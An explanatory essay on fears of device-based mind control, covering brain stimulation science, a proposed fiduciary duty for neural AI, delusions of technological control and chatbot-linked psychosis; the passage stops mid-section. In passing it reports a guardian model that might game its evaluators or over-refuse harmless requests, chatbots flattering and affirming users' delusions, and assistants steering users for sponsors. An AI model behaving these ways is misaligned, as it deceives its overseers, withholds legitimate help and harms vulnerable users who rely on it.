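Externalism seems better suited to hidden influence, because victims would pass the internalist test if a manipulator could change both what they want and how they judge their wants. But every desire has causes that the person didn't choose, including upbringing and advertising, so externalists need a way to tell which causes matter. Asking whether people would object if they knew the whole story is a reasonable start. The man in the coffeehouse would probably be angry to learn that the couple was fake and that the glasses had been tracking his pupils,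 but he probably wouldn't mind learning that a billboard had reminded him of the car.

Pugh and colleagues also consider freedom from domination, which people can lose without anyone interfering with them. A slave whose kind owner never gives orders is still unfree, because the owner could start giving them at any time. Similarly, an implant's user might be less free merely because someone could take over the device. If undetectable attacks became common, patients could never be sure that their actions were their own, a perverse result for a treatment meant to give them more control over their lives. Taken strictly, though, this standard would make almost everyone with a hackable phone unfree to some degree, so it needs to account for how likely and how serious the interference would be.

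### A duty of loyalty

Closed-loop stimulators raise a related problem even when nobody hacks them, because the patient cannot check each decision the software makes. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI linked to the brain should owe its user a fiduciary duty, like the one a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client.

The main reason is that users cannot see how the software interprets their brain signals. People who press the wrong key can see the wrong letter on the screen, but if a BCI slightly misreads someone's intention, or steers it towards a sponsor's product, the result may look reasonable. The system may also act within milliseconds, or use brain activity that comes before the person is aware of having decided anything. The law already imposes special duties on people whose power over others' intimate affairs is hard for those others to monitor.

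A duty of loyalty would forbid the system to put its maker's profits or a third party's interests above the user's welfare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add a duty of care, which covers careful testing and respect for the user's choices, and a duty to keep brain data confidential.

They apply this to a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The software might detect preparatory brain activity before the person has consciously decided to reach for something. A system designed only for speed might move the arm at once. A loyal one would use the early signal to get ready, but wait for the conscious intention before moving the arm. A separate "guardian" model would check every proposed action and block any that broke these rules.

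The guardian could also fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to satisfy its evaluators without becoming loyal, or refuse so many harmless requests that the device becomes useless. A company under financial pressure could weaken it, so they also want outside reviewers and legal penalties. Even a loyal stimulator would need to know what is best for the user, such as whether to follow Betty's wish to stop or her wish to recover.

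Their model law applies only to businesses that handle neural data, so it would not cover Rosenberg's talking earbuds unless they also recorded such data. Yet someone wearing those earbuds also could not check why the assistant recommended a particular car. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe similar duties, and his broader proposal would fit wearable assistants better.

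### Small effects on many people

None of these writers claims that anyone is using devices to take full control of people today. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress and focus. Rosenberg mostly predicts what companies could do with their products if governments do not stop them.

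People who hold this view think, unlike the sceptics, that influence can matter long before it amounts to control. Suppose that 50 million voters use the same assistant, and it speaks slightly more warmly of one candidate. If this changes the vote of one user in 200, it moves 250,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Almost all of those voters could give sensible reasons for their choice, and none could prove that the assistant had changed it.

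These numbers are invented, and a real assistant might change far fewer votes or none. But campaigners and advertisers usually push people in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out, whereas one company could push all its users the same way at once.

This reasoning does not apply to brain implants, because too few people have them. The concern with implants is serious harm to a small number of patients, which better security would help prevent. Security would do much less to protect people from a persuasive assistant in their ears, because in Rosenberg's scenario the influence comes from the company that runs the assistant or from its paying sponsors.

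## The case that the fear is mostly mistaken

Sceptics can accept that a criminal might hack an insulin pump or that an AI assistant might sway a shopper, but they reject the idea that a device could secretly control what its owner thinks. Some neuroscientists say that brain stimulation cannot implant a belief, however capable the software. The history of psychiatry is another reason for doubt, because people described machines that controlled their thoughts long before anyone could have built one.

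### Charge without a message

In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Takashi Kozai (2026) compares the brain to an office building. One office sends a request to another on a different floor, which deals with it and replies. The reply means something because of who asked and who answered. Electrical stimulation instead puts a charge on the wires that run through the walls to every office. Lights flicker and speakers crackle. Everyone can tell that something happened, but nobody knows who sent the charge, whom it was for or what to do about it.

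Researchers can check the comparison using touch, because they can ask people what they feel. Pulses in the hand area of the brain produce sensations that seem to come from a particular finger, and more charge makes them stronger. But one electrode may produce buzzing, the next one tapping, and another further away a feeling of cold. Researchers can only learn which sensation an electrode produces by sending pulses and asking. In the visual area, an electrode produces a small spot of light or darkness, and the spots do not combine into a face. According to Kozai, it takes months to get one electrode to produce a buzz, or a smudge of light that fades after about a minute.

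A belief would be far harder to produce. The belief "my neighbour is dishonest" links a particular person to an idea of honesty and to memories of what he has done, and nobody knows how to find all of that in someone's brain. A secret manipulator would also struggle to check whether the manipulation had worked, because repeatedly asking the victim about their opinions would soon attract attention. Software could watch the victim's behaviour instead, but behaviour is a slow and ambiguous guide to belief.

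Kozai adds that a seamless artificial world would take millions of electrodes, which could not fit in the skull without displacing most of the brain. This is a good answer to the fear of living in a simulation, but a manipulator may want much less than a simulated world. *The Myth of Mind Control* (Horgan, 2004) describes how researchers in Brooklyn steered rats through an obstacle course by stimulating cells that register whisker sensations. The rats had learned to treat the sensation as a cue, much as a horse responds to a tug on the reins.

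In 1963, the neuroscientist José Delgado, whose 1969 book Rafferty relies on, stopped a charging bull by pressing a switch on a radio transmitter linked to an implant in its brain. The bull may have lost its aggression or just its ability to keep running, and the demonstration alone cannot show which. Quanta Magazine's *Can Machines Control Our Brains?* (2021) recounts the scene but says of current technology that "we're not close to anything resembling mind control".

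Kozai's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a device could write a chosen belief into the brain. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a device could change a mood or a craving, because that requires no message. The argument does not apply to phones and earbuds, which can deliver speech. Spoken words reach the brain in a form the listener already understands, with a speaker and a subject, and an electrical pulse has neither. If Kozai is right, speech would be a better way to change a belief than electrical stimulation.

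### From the air loom to AI

In 1810 the apothecary John Haslam published a book about James Tilly Matthews, a former tea merchant who was a patient at London's Bethlem hospital, better known as Bedlam. Matthews believed that a gang in a nearby cellar was tormenting him with a machine called the air loom. As Jay (2014) explains in *Illustrations of Madness: James Tilly Matthews and the Air Loom*, the machine supposedly wove gases into a magnetic "warp" that the gang directed at its victims. Matthews thought the gang had put a magnet in his brain to make this easier. He believed they could force thoughts into his head, which he called "brain-saying", and make him repeat their words. He also believed that similar gangs controlled the prime minister, William Pitt.

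Matthews took his details from the science of his day. The chemistry of gases was new, and followers of Franz Anton Mesmer claimed to influence people through an invisible magnetic fluid. Jay's longer essay, *James Tilly Matthews and the Air Loom*, mentions a fellow prisoner in France who asked Matthews in 1795 whether he knew the art of "talking with your brains", and told him it was done with a magnet. The air loom did not exist, but Matthews's account contains most elements of the modern fear, including the implant, the remote operators and the leaders who don't know that someone else is choosing their words.

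In 1919 the Austrian psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who blamed an "influencing machine" for their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. The machines they described used the most advanced technology of the time but always had something inexplicable about them, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of two centuries of such cases. Tausk thought the strange experiences came first and patients later came to believe in the machine as an explanation.

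The machines that patients describe in delusions of control have changed with technology. The records of 120 Slovenian patients between 1881 and 2000 show more delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived. American hospital records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about telephones, radio, television and radar. In 1997 doctors reported the case of a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. Later patients described electronic chips in their bodies. One group of researchers proposed this as a new syndrome, but most other researchers considered it an old delusion involving new technology.

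Several of the patients who blamed the internet had never used it. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (2014) notes that almost all the reported cases involved people relatively unfamiliar with the technology. Their unfamiliarity is some of the best evidence for the historical argument, because it suggests they probably picked up the idea from the culture around them.

The most detailed recent figures come from a Los Angeles treatment programme for people with psychosis, a condition in which someone partly loses touch with reality. *‘The algorithm is hacked’* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the records of 228 adults who attended between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 had some that involved new technology. Forty thought that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi, and 21 believed there were hidden cameras, microphones or other devices.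 Several said that someone had implanted a microchip or other device in their head.

The odds that a patient had such a delusion rose by about 15% a year. Over seven years, this would make the odds more than two and a half times as high, but the estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with a total rise of anywhere from about 6% to more than sixfold. Staff may also have become more likely to ask about technology. The count of cases is another reason for caution, because the paper's table of patient characteristics lists only 77 people with technology delusions, not 104.

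Culture may also matter less than these examples suggest. A 2025 meta-analysis, summarised on the mental health research site The Mental Elf, found only a modest relationship between culture and the themes of delusions, and persecution was the most common theme. The machine in a patient's delusion may just be the part that changes most visibly.

### Vaccine microchips and 5G

Most people who believe in hidden technology are not mentally ill. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rumours spread that vaccines contained microchips and that 5G mobile networks helped transmit the virus. Both claims are false. Radio waves cannot carry a virus. Even a chip like those vets put in pets could not track anyone's movements, because it has no battery and responds only to a scanner held close to it.

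Estimates of how many people believe the microchip claim vary, partly because surveys word it differently. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Conspiracy vs. Science* surveyed 1,134 American adults in summer and autumn 2021. Nine percent agreed with the statement "Vaccinations for COVID-19 implant microchips to track people", and 19% were unsure.

YouGov polled 1,500 American adults for The Economist in July 2021. It asked how likely it was that the US government was using the vaccine "to microchip the population", according to The Week's *51 percent of unvaccinated individuals think the COVID-19 vaccine contains a microchip*. Twenty percent said this was definitely or probably true, and 14% weren't sure. Only 5% chose "definitely", according to the Miami Herald's *1 in 5 Americans believes microchips are hidden in COVID vaccines*. Some people who chose "probably true" might have said they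 were unsure if they had taken the Carsey survey. The two results are closer if we count everyone who did not reject the claim, which was 28% in the Carsey survey and 34% in YouGov's.

The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Can the Government Control Hurricanes?* found that agreement with a nearly identical statement in spring 2025 was within one percentage point of the 2021 figure.

These surveys were about chips that track people or that the government puts in them, so they do not measure belief in mind control. They do not measure mental illness either. About 2–3% of people in the UK and Australia experience psychosis at some point in their lives, according to the University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients ‘living in metaphor’*. If the American rate is similar, then even if all of these people agreed with the Carsey statement, they would make up at most about a third of the 9% who did.

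### What clinicians know about delusions of control

A delusion of control, or of influence, is a fixed belief that an outside force is directing a person's mind or body. A quarter of the Los Angeles patients with delusions had this kind. People may feel that they are watching themselves from a distance while something else moves them or supplies their thoughts. They really do have this experience, and it is often terrifying, even when their explanation for it is wrong.

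Bokhari and colleagues describe a psychological model of how delusions of persecution develop. Something odd or upsetting happens, such as hearing a voice, and the person looks for a meaning. Anxiety brings threatening explanations to mind, and the person settles on one with too little evidence. They then avoid the supposed threat, so they never find out that it was harmless. One man in the Los Angeles study thought his upstairs neighbours were tampering with his Wi-Fi, so he refused to use his mobile phone at home and lost the chance to see that nothing would happen.

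According to one theory, disturbed signalling by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes trivial events seem important. Connected devices produce such events all day. Burns and colleagues mention a patient who became frightened when the name of her Twitter app changed to X, and others who grew suspicious when a router reset itself.

Because apps do track people, clinicians can't diagnose a delusion just by asking whether a fear sounds strange. They look at how certain the person is, how much of the day the fear takes up, how much distress it causes and whether it stops the person from living normally. They also need to understand the technology, because a psychiatrist who doesn't know how social media platforms choose posts might treat a correct observation as a symptom, or miss a symptom because it sounds like an ordinary complaint about privacy.

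Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people examine and test their beliefs, has the strongest evidence among psychological approaches to persecutory delusions. In one case, a therapist and a patient with an internet-themed delusion agreed on what the belief predicted, then used the internet together and found that the prediction did not come true. Doctors also use antipsychotic drugs, and there is no evidence that these work differently when a delusion is about technology. For patients who fear surveillance, Bokhari and colleagues suggest considering long-acting injections rather than electronic systems that check whether someone has taken their pills.

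There is only weak evidence that AI themes make people with such beliefs more dangerous to others. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) examined 29 legal decisions in Quebec about people whose delusions involved AI or similar technology. Violence towards others appeared in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central to the delusion and in 8 of the other 14. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. It also can't be used to estimate how often people with AI delusions become violent, because it includes only cases where a court or tribunal was already considering whether someone was dangerous.

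### When a chatbot agrees

Unlike Matthews's air loom, a chatbot can reply to the person who fears it. If someone writes that an AI is controlling their thoughts, an overly agreeable model may respond as if this were true, prompt them for details and help them develop an explanation of how the control works. Bokhari and colleagues describe four roles a chatbot may play: triggering symptoms in someone who was well, worsening existing symptoms, helping to develop the delusion, or becoming its subject. The label "AI psychosis" covers all four, but it is not a medical diagnosis.

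The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly news stories, early clinical reports and surveys. One survey of 1,003 young adults found that those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use AI intensively, to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner, and to report delusion-related content in their conversations. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), nobody knows how many people have become psychotic after heavy chatbot use, but the number appears to be small.

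In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. These signs are not diagnoses, and many of the people may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT.

The company had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. In October it said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve its models' responses, partly by teaching them not to affirm beliefs with no basis in reality. Only a study of users' health could show whether better responses lead to fewer people becoming ill.

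None of this evidence can settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. The survey looked at people at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the heavy use is an early symptom. News reports leave out the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. To find out, researchers would need to follow users from before any of them became ill and compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

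Even so, these cases are awkward for the sceptics, because an AI may have strengthened a false belief through a screen alone. But there is no sign that the AI or anybody else chose the delusion.

### What a history of false alarms cannot show

Matthews was wrong about the air loom but right about several things that sounded just as unlikely. He had carried secret peace proposals between London and Paris and met Pitt, and the French had locked him up as a suspected spy. Haslam treated his stories of espionage as symptoms. In 1809 two independent doctors found Matthews sane, but the hospital refused to release him, saying he was there "by the order and with the knowledge of Government". Jay concludes that Matthews was a political prisoner, as he had always said.

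Governments have also tried to control minds in secret. In 1953 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began MKUltra, a research programme on changing and directing human behaviour. Its staff and contractors gave LSD and other drugs to people without their knowledge. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, and the public learned about the programme through investigations over the following years. Anyone who complained at the time that government agents were drugging strangers to control their minds would have sounded delusional.

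MKUltra shows that officials can want to control minds and can keep the attempt secret for years, but not that they can succeed. The surviving files describe people whom the experiments harmed or confused, but no reliable way to control what someone thinks. So many files are gone that we cannot rule out every success, but a method that worked would probably have been used later.

The historical argument is about how much a feeling of being controlled can prove. The feeling alone is much better evidence of illness than of a device, as some rough figures show. If about one person in 40 experiences psychosis, and a fifth of them come to feel controlled, as in the Los Angeles study, then about one person in 200 will feel controlled because of illness. Only about one person in 40,000 has a brain stimulator, on the estimate given earlier, and most of those devices will never be hacked.

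This reasoning does not show that any particular device is safe. Kohno's group could disable a heart defibrillator by radio, even though beliefs about air looms were false. The reasoning is also weaker for someone who has a stimulator, because a wrong setting can change a patient's mood. Such a person should have the device checked before anyone dismisses the complaint.

### What a worried person can do

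Someone who fears that a device is controlling them deserves a proper answer, and can check a good deal:

1. Find out whether any device can act on the body at all. Brain stimulators and pacemakers require an operation, which leaves medical records, and patients usually receive a card that identifies the implant. A fitness watch that only takes readings cannot put thoughts into anyone's head.
2. If there is such a device, ask the clinic that looks after it to read its logs. Many pumps and stimulators record doses or changes in settings, which staff can compare with the times when something felt wrong.
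3. Ask the maker about recalls and security updates, using the contact details in the device's paperwork.
4. For a phone, install updates, see which other devices are signed in to its accounts, and review which apps can use the microphone and location. If a partner or relative may be spying, it is safer to speak to a domestic abuse service first, from a different phone, because sudden changes could alert them.

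It helps to decide in advance what would count as a sign of tampering, check once with someone trustworthy, and then stop checking. Bokhari and colleagues list repeated checking and reassurance seeking among the things that sustain these delusions. A chatbot is a poor judge of whether tampering has occurred because it may simply agree with the person asking. Anyone considering switching off or removing a medical device, or stopping prescribed medicine, should speak to the clinic first.

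It is worth seeing a doctor if the fear persists after these checks, if it disturbs sleep or work, or if thoughts seem to come from somewhere else. Lack of sleep, drugs, medicines and physical illness can cause such experiences, so a doctor will want to check for them too. A person can ask for help with the fear and sleeplessness without accepting that the belief is false. Early help is especially important for young people, because psychosis usually first appears between the ages of 16 and 30.

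If the person is thinking of suicide, feels driven to hurt someone, plans to cut a device out of their body, or hears voices giving orders, they or someone with them should call the emergency services straight away. Relatives can help more by asking what the experience is like and offering to come to the appointment than by mocking the belief or pretending to share it.

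## What a device can make a nerve, muscle or mood do

Electrical stimulation can make a paralysed person feel a touch on the hand, a blind person see a spot of light and a person with Parkinson's disease stop shaking. It can also change someone's mood, and they may not realise what caused the change. These effects depend on which cells the current reaches.

### How a pulse makes a neuron fire

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the fluid around it. An electrode shifts electric charge in that fluid. If this makes the inside of the cell less negative by very roughly 15 thousandths of a volt or more, the neuron fires an impulse down its axon, the long fibre that carries signals to other cells. *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces* explains that a shift in the opposite direction can prevent the neuron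 from firing.

An electrode cannot select neurons by what they do. It affects those that are close enough, and a common rule of thumb for how close is:

I = k × r²

In the formula I = kr², I is the current, r is the greatest distance at which it can fire a neuron directly, and k is a constant that differs between cells. *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* gives an average k of 1,292 microamps (millionths of an amp) per square millimetre. At that value, 20 microamps can fire neurons up to 0.12 millimetres away, and 80 microamps can fire them up to 0.25 millimetres away. Quadrupling the current therefore doubles the radius and multiplies the volume by eight. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so the smaller sphere holds a few hundred and the larger one perhaps two thousand.

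Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* that pulses also fire axons passing the electrode, so the cells that respond do not form a neat sphere around it. Some nearby cells stay quiet while others much further away respond. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) sent single pulses of 5 to 50 microamps through one electrode at a time in three monkeys. Neurons across the array fired within 12 milliseconds, usually followed by inhibition lasting up to 150 milliseconds. A larger current made neurons more likely to fire but also prolonged the inhibition.

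Small electrodes close to their target need less current. Electrodes on the brain's surface are typically 1.5 to 3 millimetres wide. They need thousands of microamps to produce a feeling of touch, whereas electrodes that penetrate the cortex need less than 100, according to *Somatosensation Evoked by Cortical Surface Stimulation of the Human Primary Somatosensory Cortex*. But each penetrating electrode covers very little of the brain, so producing a complicated sensation takes many of them.

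### Touch and spots of light

The five people mentioned earlier, who felt touches when pulses reached their brains, had spinal cord injuries. They took part in the longest human study of this kind of stimulation. Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues report in *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans* that each participant had two electrode arrays in the part of the brain that registers touch on the hand. The researchers delivered more than 168 million pulses without a serious adverse event. The sensations stayed on the hand throughout. On average, 64% of the electrodes still produced them reliably, and in one participant 60% did so after ten years.

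In about one of every 23,000 trials, sensations continued after the pulses stopped, according to UPMC (2026), the Pittsburgh hospital group whose university partner helped run the study. Most of these sensations lasted less than ten seconds, although Xing and colleagues put the longest at about nine and a half minutes. None was painful. A participant who feels a touch when nothing is near their hand also has an obvious reason to suspect the device.

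Producing a particular sensation is much harder than producing any sensation at all. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) asked three paralysed men to design the feel of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast and a key. Each man touched a picture of the object on a tablet and adjusted four stimulation settings until the sensation seemed right, without knowing which control did what. Later he felt his own patterns again without the pictures and tried to name each object.

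Guessing would give the right answer 20% of the time. A computer program that saw only the settings identified the object 34% of the time for one man and 37% for another, and did no better than chance for the third. The men performed about as well as the program. They had a picture to help them design each sensation and could spend several minutes on it, advantages that a secret manipulator would not have.

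Researchers have also tried to imitate natural nerve activity, which surges when the skin first touches an object and then dies down. In three people, stimulation with this pattern felt more like a real press on the skin for 32% of the electrodes, according to *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*.

Artificial vision is at a similar stage. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had a 96-electrode array in her visual cortex for six months. Eighty-eight of the electrodes produced spots of light, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots. After training, she recognised letters such as L and O.

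A team in Chicago has used more electrodes. Its first participant received 400 and its second 512, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*. Surgeons there announced a third implantation on 29 October 2026. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the team compares the result to seeing the world through the holes of a colander. The device does not let anyone recognise a face or watch television.

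Stimulation can still guide behaviour if the recipient learns what it means. Hu and colleagues describe owl monkeys that learned to tell apart four patterns of pulses and used them to find food behind one of two doors. Rats learned to use pulses as a signal for infrared light, which they cannot see. These animals needed training and rewards, and probably also had to feel the pulses. Pulses to a different area, the posterior parietal cortex, did not work as a cue. A person trained this way could follow instructions sent through an implant, but would know they were receiving them.

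Some effects outlast the stimulation. *The unexpected sight* reports on a man who joined a trial of artificial vision after more than three years of complete blindness. After the stimulation began, some of his natural sight returned, and he could see movement and read large characters. Nobody had planned this recovery, and one case cannot prove that the stimulation caused it. In animals, however, repeated stimulation can enlarge the area of cortex devoted to a body part, and the change gradually reverses once the stimulation stops.

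### Movement, mood and impulses

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses much larger electrodes and currents, which affect several millimetres of tissue. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually aim for the subthalamic nucleus, a structure about a centimetre long. The part that helps control movement lies next to parts involved in motivation and emotion, so current can easily spread from one to another.

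Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that people who start DBS or a similar device-based treatment often gain three to five hours of good movement a day. Poor settings can cause involuntary movements, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also lists cognitive effects and mood changes.

Stimulation can change mood dramatically. In 1999 doctors in Paris described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who had no history of depression. When they turned on one contact of her electrode, she became deeply sad, cried and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered within about 90 seconds after they turned it off. The contact was two millimetres below the place where stimulation relieved her Parkinson's symptoms.

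This is strong evidence that current can produce a powerful emotion in someone who has no other reason to feel it. She could not have known from the feeling alone that it came from an electrode. But her sadness was about life in general, and the doctors had not chosen it. A malicious operator who discovered such an electrode contact could use it to make a patient miserable, which might be extremely dangerous, but not to select the patient's opinions.

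The effect of deep brain stimulation (DBS) on impulse control is harder to study, because the dopamine drugs that treat Parkinson's disease can also cause compulsive behavior. Some patients start to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively after surgery, and relatives may notice before the patient does. Other patients become less impulsive, because DBS often allows doctors to reduce those drugs.

In an experiment published in Science in 2007, patients learned which symbols were more likely to win, then chose between pairs of them. People usually slow down when both options are good, but patients whose stimulators were on tended to speed up. The current made them hastier but didn't determine which symbol they picked. Someone who wants to exploit a patient could still use that haste, because a person who decides too quickly is easier to cheat.

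### What Delgado did and did not show

José Delgado is famous for his radio-controlled bull, but his work with people is more relevant to hidden control. In his 1969 book he described a patient whose fingers closed whenever Delgado stimulated the motor area of his brain. The patient knew that Delgado was overriding his movement. He tried to keep his hand open but could not, and remarked that the doctor's electricity was stronger than his will.

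Another patient turned their head and body from side to side when Delgado stimulated fibres deep in the brain. The movement looked natural, and the patient thought it was voluntary. When asked why, the patient gave a different reason each time, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise.

In this case a device produced an act and the patient took it for their own, which is about as close as any experiment has come to the strongest form of the fear of hidden control. But it involved only one patient, and we have only Delgado's account. Delgado could make the patient turn, but he did not control how the patient explained the movement, and he could not have made the patient go and look for slippers.

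Delgado also built an early closed loop. In a chimpanzee, Paddy, a computer monitored the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, for a particular rhythm. Each time the rhythm appeared, the computer triggered unpleasant stimulation elsewhere in the brain. Within days the rhythm had almost disappeared. Paddy also became quieter and less motivated, and returned to normal some time after the stimulation ended.

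Delgado's experiment shows that a machine can automatically suppress a pattern of brain activity by punishing it. Rafferty's imagined dictatorship would punish disloyal thoughts in the same way. But the pattern Delgado suppressed was a simple rhythm that did not correspond to any known thought, and suppressing it dulled the animal's behavior in general.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Modern adaptive DBS usually responds to beta activity, a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to be strong when a person with Parkinson's disease is slow and stiff. One version of the software reacts quickly when beta activity crosses a single threshold. Another uses two thresholds and changes the current over several minutes to follow the rise and fall of the patient's medication.

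*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the largest test so far, the ADAPT-PD trial. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. The researchers wanted at least half of the participants to keep most of their hours of good movement after switching to adaptive stimulation, which they later defined as losing less than two hours a day. With two thresholds, 91% met this standard, compared with 79% with one. There were no serious problems with the device.

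This standard was easy to meet, because a participant could do somewhat worse than before and still meet it. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the average gain at around 1.4 hours a day, with large differences between people. In the two-threshold mode, 22 participants had more good hours than before and 13 had fewer. About 45% preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer good hours. They may have valued something that the movement diaries did not record, such as steadier symptoms. Their preference also means that a patient's satisfaction is a poor test of whether the software is working as intended.

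Beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation between patients in the severity of their movement symptoms, although changes within one person may be more informative. A heartbeat or sudden movement can contaminate the recording and make the device respond wrongly. Beta activity is also only weakly and inconsistently related to mood, so today's commercial systems could not use it to steer someone's emotions.

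Depression is therefore a more important test. Results from ordinary DBS have been mixed. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly. Two larger trials stopped early because interim results showed no significant difference between real stimulation and the control treatment. If doctors openly trying to improve a patient's mood often fail, a secret operator could not count on success either.

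One explanation is that depression looks different in each brain. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* describes how researchers led by Katherine Scangos tried to solve this in a single patient. They first placed temporary electrodes at many sites in her brain to find activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. A permanent implant then stimulated that place whenever the activity appeared, in bursts of about six seconds, up to 300 times a day. She could not feel the bursts themselves, and her depression lifted.

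Her implant detected a state related to mood and changed it with pulses she did not feel, without anyone approving each burst. But she had agreed to the treatment and knew what it was for. Her doctors also needed her cooperation, because they found the right site by stimulating and asking how she felt. The treatment moved her mood in one general direction and did not supply particular thoughts.

There are very few such cases. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a review, found five studies of closed-loop treatment for psychiatric illness, each with one to five patients. Only one concerned depression. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial now under way that repeats the search for personal signals in more people with depression. In the trial's final stage, patients do not know whether the pulses follow their brain activity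 or a fixed schedule, so the results should show whether the personal signal helps.

Closed-loop stimulation has a better record in epilepsy. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that patients in a long-term study had about 44% fewer seizures after one year and a median of around 75% fewer by the ninth year. Seizures are much easier to target than moods because their electrical signature is stronger and clearer.

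### Devices outside the skull

Several technologies can act on the brain, nerves or muscles without surgery. The four in the table all need equipment on or almost touching the body, though someone could operate a worn device remotely.

| Method | Equipment and reach | Usual effect | Does the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stimulation | A coil against the head and a bulky power unit; reaches 2–3 cm | A muscle twitch or flash of light; relief of depression after weeks of sessions | Yes, from loud clicks and tapping on the scalp |
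| Focused ultrasound | Transducers on the head, usually with scans to aim them; reaches deep structures | Small, temporary changes in brain activity | Often not, though some people hear a sound |
| Balance currents | Electrodes behind the ears and a small battery unit | Swaying, or veering to one side | Usually, as tingling or a feeling of tilting |
| Muscle stimulation | Pads on the skin and a small battery unit | Movement of a finger, hand or limb | Yes, as tingling and a visible movement |

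Magnetic stimulation sends a brief, very large current through a coil, and the changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the brain beneath it. The field weakens quickly with distance, so a coil hidden across a room would do nothing. Even a coil held against the head is imprecise. It can make a thumb twitch, but researchers find it difficult to use it to produce an artificial sense of touch.

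Focused ultrasound is the technique most relevant to hidden effects on the brain, because it can reach deep structures without surgery and people may not feel it. In 2025, researchers at University College London and Oxford tested a helmet with 256 transducers on seven volunteers. They aimed it at a small brain region that relays visual signals and changed activity in the visual cortex for at least 40 minutes. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner while a mask held their heads still. The researchers measured brain activity and did not show that they could change anyone's choices.

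An electric current of one or two thousandths of an amp, acting on the balance nerves of the inner ear, makes a standing person lean towards the positive electrode. Japanese researchers used this effect in 2005 to steer walking people left and right by remote control. Steering works best when people cannot see where they are going and so cannot correct their course. The wearer can still choose to stop walking.

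Electrical muscle stimulation gives a computer the most direct control over movement. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, brought together 24 specialists to discuss such systems. Physiotherapists already use muscle stimulation in rehabilitation, and games have used small shocks to make players let go of a button. The strongest systems can produce movements that are difficult or impossible to resist in the moment.

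Until recently, programmers had to write each movement a muscle stimulator produced in advance. A 2025 prototype from the University of Chicago takes a spoken request and pictures from the wearer's point of view. A language model works out what the hand should do, other software checks this against the limits of human joints, and the stimulator moves the hand. The prototype can guide someone through opening a childproof pill bottle without a program written for that task.

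The AI in this prototype chooses a physical action and the device carries it out. This is close to the feared AI control of the body, but the wearer has put on the pads and asked for help. The movements are also coarse, because pads on the skin cannot easily target the small, deep muscles of the hand. A wearer who objects can take the pads off, unless the stimulation prevents it.

People are better at noticing a movement than at judging who started it. In an experiment presented in 2019, muscle stimulation made people react tens of milliseconds faster than they could alone. When the stimulation came shortly before they would have moved on their own, they still tended to feel that they had acted themselves. This worked because they already intended to make that movement, so someone whose arm moved unexpectedly would be harder to fool.

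### Why a phone signal does not fire neurons

Phones and Wi-Fi routers also send energy into the head without electrodes, but an electric field can't stimulate a neuron if it reverses direction too fast. The neuron's membrane takes time to build up charge, and each reversal cancels the previous push before the membrane can respond.

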